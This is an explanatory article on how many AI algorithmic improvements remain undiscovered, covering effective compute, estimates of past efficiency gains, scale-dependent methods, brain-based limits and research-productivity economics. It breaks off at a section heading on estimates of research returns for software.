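# How many AI algorithms remain undiscovered, and how fast automated researchers could find them

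## What is the stock of undiscovered AI algorithms?

AI systems become more capable when developers train them with more computing power and when researchers find methods that get more capability from the same computing power. People in the field loosely call these methods algorithms. The stock of undiscovered AI algorithms consists of the network designs, training procedures and ways of handling data that nobody has found yet and that would let today's chips do more than they do now.

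The size of the stock matters because AI systems are starting to do AI research. If they come to do most of it, research labour could grow very fast while the supply of chips grows slowly, since chip factories take years to build. How far AI would then improve depends on how many better methods remain and how hard they are to find. Some researchers think better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, with hardware and human labour held fixed. They call this a software intelligence explosion, and a small stock of undiscovered algorithms would rule it out.

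### What counts as an algorithmic improvement

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Researchers can improve almost every part of this process. They can change the architecture, which is the network's layout and how information flows through it, or the optimizer, the rule that sets how far each parameter moves at each step. They can change the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. They can filter the training data, or have one model write data for another. They can also change how the finished model uses computing power, for example by having it work through many intermediate steps before it answers, as "reasoning models" do.

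*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) classes all of this as software, along with every other improvement except more compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, also uses "software progress" in preference to "algorithmic progress", which it describes as probably a misnomer because better data may account for most of the recent gains. The older term is still in common use, so readers have to take "algorithm" to include data methods.

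The move from LSTMs to Transformers is a good example. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary of what came before. A Transformer can draw directly on every earlier word at each step. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of small sizes and compared how much computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), each needed to predict text equally well. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Part of this gain came from refinements that researchers added to the Transformer after its invention, but all of it came from arranging the same kind of arithmetic differently.

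### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

To compare improvements as different as a new optimizer and a cleaner dataset, researchers convert both into computing power. They fix a level of capability and ask how much training compute a developer needs to reach it. Algorithmic efficiency, written $A$, is the inverse of that amount. Effective compute is physical compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

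$$\text{effective compute} = A \times C$$

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and set $A = 1$ for its current method. Its researchers then find a method that reaches the same result with half the compute, so $A = 2$. The laboratory can now train the same model with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Or it can use all $10^{24}$ FLOP and get the model that the old method would have produced with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, as if it had doubled its hardware. If the laboratory also doubles its number of chips, its effective compute is four times what it was at the start.

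Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and over long periods algorithms can contribute more. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, cites an example from outside AI. A US presidential advisory council reported in 2010 that computers had become 43 million times faster at a benchmark production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

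The formula simplifies by treating $A$ as a single number. The gain from an algorithm can change with the size of the training run, which researchers call scale dependence. In the LSTM comparison, the Transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled while compute rose thirtyfold. Estimates of what a method is worth, or of the stock as a whole, are therefore meaningful only at a stated scale.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is hard to fit into the definition for a different reason. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold only if we leave out the compute used to train the large model, without which the small one could not exist. Distillation reduces the compute needed to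 reach an old level of capability, but it does not let a frontier developer reach a new level with the budget it already has, which is what effective compute is supposed to measure.

### Training, experiment and inference compute

The definition above concerns training compute, the computation used to produce a model. Two other uses compete for the same chips. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, as opposed to the final training run of a product. Inference compute is used to run trained models, whether they are answering customers or doing research.

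An algorithmic improvement may help with one of these without helping the others. A better optimizer reduces the compute needed for the final training run, and probably for many experiments too, but not the compute needed to run the finished model. A method that makes a model need less compute to run lets a laboratory run more copies of it. Davidson and colleagues point out that if the copies do research, this is like hiring more researchers. Reasoning models instead use extra inference compute to become more capable.

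Experiment compute affects discovery most directly, because the value of many ideas becomes clear only in large tests. Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Other ideas help only at large scale. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training for reasoning would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, although both became very important for its successors. Even with a perfect description of either method, a researcher in 2019 might have tried it, seen no benefit and abandoned it.

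### Where the word "overhang" came from

Writers on AI have long suspected that computers could do much more than anyone knows how to make them do. In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from his late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson (LessWrong, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that hardware was far ahead of AI theory, so getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump in capability.

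Anders Sandberg used the term "hardware overhang" for this idea in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. The talk's companion paper, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), examines the claim that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI within a couple of decades. In the post, Sandberg argues that the change would be more gradual if human-level AI arrived early, while hardware was still the bottleneck. The first such AI would then need about the biggest machine its makers could afford, leaving little for extra copies, and further progress would follow the growth of hardware. If software is the bottleneck instead, chips will keep improving long after they are good enough. AI will then arrive later and the change will be abrupt, because whoever finds the algorithm can immediately run many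 copies, or very fast ones.

On this account, the overhang grows until someone finds the algorithm, a point that *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) also quotes. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, called the same situation a "computing overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* similarly defines it as a situation in which enough hardware exists to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software for one.

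Later writers used "overhang" in other senses. In July 2020, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones worried about an "AI overhang" in a post excerpted in Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?*. He meant that companies could already build something far more powerful than GPT-3, then the leading language model, but had not realised it. In his view, they could do so without a new algorithm if they decided to spend a hundred times more.

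*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, the first of two posts from around 2021, argues that the human brain runs a learning algorithm much better than anything in AI, and that existing kinds of computer could run it once somebody worked out the mathematics. The post calls this an "algorithmic overhang". A commenter objected that people already called it a "hardware overhang". The commenter thought either name was defensible but that they could not both be right, since readers evidently disagreed about whether the word before "overhang" names what is in surplus or what is in short supply. The author conceded the point. A comment under *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* distinguishes more clearly between what existing algorithms could do on new hardware and what new algorithms could do on existing hardware.

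Algorithmic overhang in the second of those senses is the capability that the stock of undiscovered algorithms would jointly add on existing hardware. It depends on how much the gains from those algorithms overlap, as well as on how many algorithms there are. For example, two undiscovered methods might each halve the cost of training by removing the same waste, in which case finding both would still only halve the cost.

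A decent argument against expecting a large overhang is that developers would already have used every improvement they could find on the way to human-level AI. One participant made this argument in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and doubted that big, easy gains would remain untouched until then. Another suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike existing ones that it does nothing until it suddenly works, but pointed out that this jump would itself need explaining. The first participant's argument seems strong for gains that developers know how to achieve, but much weaker for gains that nobody has thought of.

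### Existing, within reach, and worth finding

Claims about how much is left to discover often conflate three quantities. The first is the set of improvements that exist in principle. Davidson and colleagues estimate something like this when they suggest, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about twelve orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches effective physical limits. Their estimate doesn't indicate whether anybody can find the methods needed to achieve those gains.

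Today's researchers could reach only some of the undiscovered algorithms, and even a simple one may be out of reach. The 2021 posts guess that the brain's core learning algorithm would fit into a handful of scientific papers, but admit that this is gut instinct. A commenter replied that evolution might have stumbled on something really complicated. If the guess is right, an enormous improvement exists that is short enough to read in a week, yet generations of scientists have failed to write it down. Adding people may not help much. Sandberg thought that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 working for ten, because experiments take time and the next step has to wait for their results.

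Whether a method is worth finding also depends on how much compute the search takes. Suppose a method would halve the compute for a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but finding it takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of experiments. The method saves $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per run, so a laboratory that plans only one such run would spend more compute on the search than it saved. A laboratory that plans two such runs, or one run twice as large, would save more than it spent. Improvements can therefore become worth finding simply because training runs have grown. Copying weakens the incentive to search, because if rivals can reproduce a method soon after its discovery, the laboratory that found it keeps only part of the benefit, even where the field as a whole gains.

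Distinguishing these quantities resolves some apparent disagreements. The Epoch AI essay argues that large gains at a fixed level of training compute are probably not easy to find, because otherwise someone would likely have found them already. That is reasonable evidence about which gains researchers can reach and how much effort it takes, but weak evidence about how many exist. The essay could be right even if there is room for twelve orders of magnitude of improvement.

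Three main models describe how the stock changes as researchers draw on it. In the fishing-out model, each discovery leaves fewer or harder ideas behind, so the same effort yields less over time. In models of recombinant growth, new ideas are combinations of old ones, so each discovery adds possible combinations and the stock grows. In the third model, the ideas that can be found depend on who is searching. Human researchers, large numbers of AI agents of ordinary skill, and a much more able system might each be able to reach only part of the stock, and any of them could run out of things to find while most of it remained undiscovered. More than one of these models could be true at once. For instance, the whole stock could keep growing while the part that a given kind of researcher can reach runs out.

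## How much have better algorithms gained so far, and how much could remain?

Past gains are the main evidence about how much improvement remains. By most estimates, algorithmic efficiency has grown severalfold a year, so a developer needs perhaps a third, or even a tenth, of last year's training compute to match last year's capability. These estimates are less certain than they appear, and they measure several different things. Much of the gain may also have come from larger training runs and better data, with relatively few new algorithms contributing.

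### How researchers estimate past gains

Most estimates start from a list of published models, with each model's training compute, performance and release date. Researchers pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The line is often fitted to only a handful of models, which can produce absurd estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 240 million times.

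The alternative is to fit a statistical model of performance as a function of both compute and date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year, which people usually round to 3.

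Statistical models commonly assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of these papers estimated. Anson Ho, who co-wrote that paper, concedes in his Epoch AI essay that the objection may be devastating.

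The essay collects several later estimates, most of which mainly concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They only partly cover post-training, the later phases in which human feedback or practice on problems makes the model more useful.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pretraining only |
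| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3x | 2x to 40x | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho and others (December 2025) | 6x | 2x to 50x | Mostly pretraining; two other methods gave 10x and 20x |
| Aaron Scher (2025) | 16x | 2x to 200x | Mostly pretraining; cost of matching a capability already reached |
| Epoch AI essay (2026) | 10x | 2x to 50x | All training compute; Ho's personal best guess |

The first range is wider than the original paper's because a later calculation used updated data. Scher's range is for his overall guess of 20x, which is slightly above his median estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.5x for Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

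The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper measured how well models predict text, whereas later estimates mostly use benchmark scores, which developers can raise by choosing training data that resemble the test. Scher's number measures how fast developers catch up with existing models. These developers already know that the result is possible, and can often train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match. This can't fully explain the high estimates, because some of the studies tried to exclude such models and still found very fast progress.

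Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of about 3x to 4x a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and argues that they are largely unrelated. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

Outside language models, rates vary even more. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives several examples. The compute needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For programs that play Go, efficiency doubled every four months, but that analysis was rougher and covered a shorter period. Across computer science, close to half of all families of algorithms barely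 improved on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Some of the families that barely improved may already be close to the best possible, and others may have better versions that researchers have looked for but not found.

### Which innovations produced the gains

If software improved tenfold a year, a model from late 2024, such as DeepSeek-V3, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds so large a gain hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are.

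Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which algorithmic changes produced the gains. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. They used estimates from other papers for methods that are hard to test at small scale.

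| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a modern optimizer, in place of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.87x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions in place of the original sinusoidal method | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU, a different nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling step | 1.09x |
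| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05x |
| Mixture of experts, in which each word passes through only part of the network (from other papers) | about 2x |

These gains do not simply multiply. When the researchers reverted four components together, the loss was 1.33x, compared with the 3.43x implied by the individual results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. The papers that introduced these methods also reported much larger gains than later papers found. Anyone who estimates the stock by adding up published improvements, or by guessing how many similar ones are still to come, will therefore overestimate it.

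The two large gains came from changes whose value depends on scale. One was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. For each kind of network, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$L - 1.9 = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and $C$ is training compute. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To keep up, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute to the power $0.093/0.067 \approx 1.39$. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by $10^{0.39}$, or about 2.4. An advantage of 6 at $10^{15}$ FLOP becomes more than 3,000 at $10^{22}$, without anybody inventing anything in between.

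The other was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow about equally. To measure the gain from switching, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the loss that a run with compute $C$ would reach with Kaplan's division, and then the smaller compute $C'$ that would reach the same loss with the Chinchilla balance. The gain is $C/C'$. At $10^{19}$ FLOP it is almost exactly 1, so a researcher who had found the right balance when large runs were that size would have seen almost no benefit. At $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP it is about 9.

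The first version of the paper put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930x, or 2.23x a year. The two scale-dependent changes supplied 89% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. A revision lowered the total to 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year, and the two changes still account for most of it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work as showing progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at the frontier. Over ten years, 1.5x a year compounds to 58x, and 2.5x a year compounds to about 9,500x.

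Much of this is extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, while the frontier figures are for at least 100,000 times as much compute. In the revised paper, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360x to as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x, even with the measured result at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed. LSTMs may also have been tuned less carefully than Transformers, which the field has spent years learning to train.

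Cunningham and colleagues, however, report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. GPT-2 is a small, fixed target, so larger training runs can't explain the gain. Training time also falls when programmers write faster code that performs the same operations, which Gundlach and colleagues did not count. Still, it seems too early to conclude that progress at small scale is slow.

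### The part that came from data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and neither of the changes that dominate their total is an improvement in data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that tested both datasets and training recipes. The team chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

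If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44x. The joint gain was 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over six years. The team describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the overlap looks substantial for the total saving in compute, which is what matters for the stock.

The data gains came mostly from better ways of selecting text from the same scrape of the web. There is only so much to gain by choosing well from a fixed collection, which makes this one of the clearest examples in the field of using up a finite stock. Better selection may also matter less as models grow, because a small model has limited capacity to learn, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still benefit from the good parts. Generating new data with AI models might get around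 the limit, but the experiment did not test that.

Recipes may matter more than their factor of 3.7 suggests. Many of them made large training runs possible by preventing the numbers inside the network from exploding or vanishing. A measure of compute saved at $10^{19}$ FLOP captures almost none of this benefit.

Data and scale probably both matter. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms alone.

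### What scale dependence implies for the stock

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares undiscovered algorithms to a series of pools, each of which opens when training runs become large enough for the algorithms in it to matter. A method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain on future hardware. The larger gain would also be easier to notice, even if a researcher implemented the method badly. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, a clumsy version built that year might still beat the LSTM by 100x.

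Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much efficiency rose between 2017 and 2025. It rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The doubling time would then have been about 13 months instead of 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. More of the measured gain may depend on scale than these figures reflect, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites two later studies that found gains of 7x and 20x at larger scales, still rising with compute.

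This suggests that progress would slow if compute stopped growing, though how much depends on what people have already found. At fixed compute, a known method whose advantage grows with compute can yield no further gains, but a newly discovered one would help immediately at whatever scale the field had reached. If somebody discovers an algorithm tomorrow that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the first large run could gain a factor of thousands without new chips. Scale dependence therefore means we should infer fewer discoveries from past progress, but it doesn't put a low limit on what the next discovery could be worth. Forethought similarly argues that the past is a poor guide to what recently opened pools contain, because they are unlike the earlier ones.

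### How far current methods are from the limit

A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so some best program must exist, but we can't infer from this how much better it is than current ones. People usually estimate that gap from the human brain, the only working example of a very different and apparently more efficient learner.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, explains the figure of twelve orders of magnitude. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{15}$ operations a second for about thirty years. It projects that GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$ FLOP to train, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a computation in GPT-6 is about as useful as one in a brain, software could improve by at least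 five orders of magnitude.

The note adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because human learning is far from ideal. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and the brain evolved through blind search under biological constraints. The total is nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with twelve in the middle. For comparison, even the larger estimates of past gains in language models, around 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, are a little over four orders of magnitude.

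The first five orders of magnitude depend heavily on the projection. If an AI system as capable as an adult needed $10^{27}$ FLOP with current methods, the gap would be three orders of magnitude and the total would be seven to thirteen. Basing an estimate of undiscovered algorithms on the size of one company's future training run makes sense only if that run produces something close to human ability.

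Counting only a lifetime of learning also overstates the brain's efficiency. The $10^{24}$ figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution spent selecting the structure a newborn's brain already has. This problem is similar to the one with distillation, but it may be less serious here because a genome is short compared with a trained network and can't store much specific knowledge. However, even a short genome can take an enormous search to find.

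Also, nobody knows how to convert what brain cells do into arithmetic on a chip. A learning method that is efficient in brain tissue, where memory and computation happen in the same place, could be inefficient on hardware built to multiply large tables of numbers. And language models learn far more facts, languages and specialties than any person does, so part of their extra compute goes toward that breadth.

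Even so, the brain comparison is decent evidence that current AI learns much less than brains do from the same amount of experience. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI developers have narrowed this gap much in recent years, and thinks they have mainly supplied broader and better data. If he is right, developers have made almost no progress on the largest known opportunity for improvement. That could mean that many improvements remain to be found, that they are extremely hard to find, or, most likely, both. The further four to ten orders of magnitude are much more speculative, since no existing learner demonstrates them.

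### Ceilings on components

Some parts of an AI system can have much less room for improvement than the whole. A kernel is a small program that performs a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel runs at 50% of the chip's capacity, perfect code can make it only twice as fast. More research can't raise that limit, although a different algorithm might need fewer multiplications.

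A part with lots of room for improvement may also contribute little to the whole. Suppose training involves two necessary processes, and their compute costs add. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency $A$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If $A_1 = A_2 = 2$, each process uses half the resources and $A = 1$. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises $A_2$ to 20. Then $1/A = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$, so $A$ rises only to 1.82. Even if the second process used no resources, $A$ would be only 2.

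Further work on the second process quickly becomes less valuable. In the same equation, the elasticity of $A$ with respect to $A_2$ is $A/A_2$, so a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.09% after the tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others. They think this could produce "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the parts that AI can't improve account for nearly all of the cost.

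The estimate of twelve orders of magnitude could still be right despite these ceilings, but most of the gain would have to come from methods that reduce almost every part of the compute at once, such as a better way of learning, because improving individual components yields only a few doublings of efficiency.

### Why a steady rate does not reveal the size of the stock

The rate of discovery depends on how hard people search as well as on how much is left to find, so a decade of steady improvement does not by itself show that many algorithms remain undiscovered.

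Suppose the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency that researchers find each year is proportional to both their effort and the number of doublings remaining. One field starts with 40 doublings to find, or about twelve orders of magnitude, and another starts with 12. Both find 1.5 a year, the rate in the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. After six years, each has found nine. The first field has 31 left and needs 29% more effort than at the start to keep up its pace. The second has three left and needs four times its starting effort. Their graphs of algorithmic efficiency over those six years are identical, but the second field will run out of doublings in two more years if it can maintain the rate.

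Data on effort would distinguish these two cases, but would not settle in general how much progress remains. The rate at which ideas are getting harder to find reflects conditions only near the current frontier of knowledge. Beyond it, there could be a much richer set of ideas, or progress could soon reach a hard limit.

Algorithmic efficiency can appear to grow when nobody is discovering new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithms every year and differ only in training compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer, assuming mixture of experts gives a constant 2x gain.

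## Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?

Economists have compared research effort with the rate of progress in industries from farming to computer chips, and they nearly always find that maintaining the same rate of improvement takes more and more research. AI software seems to follow the same pattern. Progress can still be very fast when ideas get harder to find every year, but that depends on how steeply the difficulty rises, which nobody has measured well for AI.

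### The fishing-out equation

The usual mathematical form of the fishing-out model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises, $R$ is research effort (for example, the number of researchers), and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

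The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if $\lambda = 1$, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if $\lambda = 0.5$, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

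The exponent $\beta$ accounts for growing difficulty. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta = 0$, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If $\beta = 0.5$, the growth rate of efficiency falls by 29% with each doubling. If $\beta = 1$, the growth rate halves with each doubling, so the team adds the same absolute amount to $A$ every year.

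To combine the two exponents, suppose that effort grows at a steady rate $g_R$ and efficiency at a steady rate $g_A$. The left side of the second equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That requires $R^{\lambda}$ to grow exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$, or $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

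When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate. So $r$ is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

In the equation, enough effort always doubles $A$ again, however large $\beta$ is. That can't be true on a fixed set of chips, so Forethought expects $r$ to fall as software approaches its physical limits and to be zero when it reaches them. We therefore can't infer from an estimate of $r$ how much remains to be found.

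### What different values of r mean

Suppose researchers have put 1,000 researcher-years into a field, efficiency is now 1, and $\lambda = 1$, so that only growing difficulty matters. The table shows how much more work they would need for each of the next three doublings.

| $r$ | Efficiency after cumulative effort doubles | Researcher-years for next doubling | For the one after | For the third |
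|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 1,690 | 4,550 | 12,260 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 640 | 1,050 | 1,720 |

Ideas are getting harder to find in all three rows, even when $r = 1.4$, because each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. A fixed team would therefore slow down. The work needed for a doubling rises by a factor of 2.7 each time when $r = 0.7$, 2 when $r = 1$ and 1.6 when $r = 1.4$. The value 1 is important mainly if AI systems do the research, because each doubling of efficiency might then also double the research workforce.

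### Research productivity outside AI

Bloom, Jones and colleagues provide the best-known evidence of rising difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For each industry or product, they divided the growth rate of some measure of technology by the "effective number of researchers" and called the result research productivity. Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, that the effective number is total research spending divided by a scientist's wage. This measure therefore treats spending on equipment and materials as if it had paid for more scientists.

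Their most striking case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but this took more than 18 times as many effective researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Similarly, crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

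Transistor density grew much faster than research effort, even as research productivity fell 18-fold. Effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or one doubling about every ten years, while density doubled about five times per decade. Dividing the growth rates gives a rough estimate of 5 for $r$ under Moore's Law. Forethought gives similar figures for computing power per dollar, about 7 historically and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be somewhat too high.

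According to Erdil and colleagues, productivity in the US economy as a whole grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, so $r$ was only about 0.27. Productivity per researcher fell both for chips and for the whole economy, yet doubling research effort produced many times more progress in chips. Learning that ideas in AI are getting harder to find would therefore give us very little evidence about whether $r$ is above 1.

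### Other reasons for falling productivity

Output per researcher could fall partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, and not only because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Useful work grows as the number of researchers raised to the power $\lambda$, so a lower $\lambda$ means more duplication. If $\lambda = 1$, growing difficulty explains the entire 18-fold fall in Moore's Law productivity. If $\lambda = 0.5$, 18 times as many researchers do only $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ times as much useful work, so difficulty rose 4.2-fold and duplication accounts for the other factor of 4.2.

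The data rarely let us separate the effects of crowding and fishing-out. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US series from Bloom and colleagues and found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research effort. This made 67 years of data about as informative as three independent observations for estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. They could not even reject $\lambda = 0$, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers a version of the equation without fishing-out, in which growth depends only on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so the diminishing returns come entirely from crowding.

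When a field expands quickly, the people who join may also be less productive on average than those already there. Clancy lists several institutional explanations: companies have retreated from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and scientists who depend on citations may choose safer topics. All of these could lower research productivity even if ideas were not getting harder to find.

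There is also a dispute about what "harder" means. Clancy cites US corn yields, which rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008 with roughly constant research effort. The gain in bushels was steady, but the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Percentages seem the right measure for algorithmic efficiency, because raising $A$ from 1 to 2 halves the compute needed for a training run, whereas raising it from 100 to 101 saves about 1%.

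Other critics think Bloom and colleagues measured the wrong thing. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that progress mostly comes from new kinds of technology, such as the car in place of the horse, so diminishing returns within each kind may not matter much. Bloom and colleagues can reasonably reply that productivity also fell on measures that span many technologies, such as years of life saved by medical research.

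In a more recent challenge, a 2025 working paper described in the magazine *Asterisk*, Teresa Fort and colleagues linked US patents to census records of firms. The average firm's patents per research dollar were 50% higher than in 1977, but the data were too variable to establish a real increase. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, roughly tripled per dollar. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also use census data and conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find.

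If so, it is puzzling that growth slowed. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets that no longer reward the most innovative firms. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US policy institute EIG, instead concludes from the same working paper that firms still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to.

This debate matters less for AI than for the wider economy. Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency by training a model, so the measurement does not depend on sales. Patent counts also don't measure the percentage gain from each idea, which is what $r$ depends on. Duplication is more of a concern, since AI companies keep many of their methods secret and probably rediscover much of each other's work.

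### Estimates of r for software

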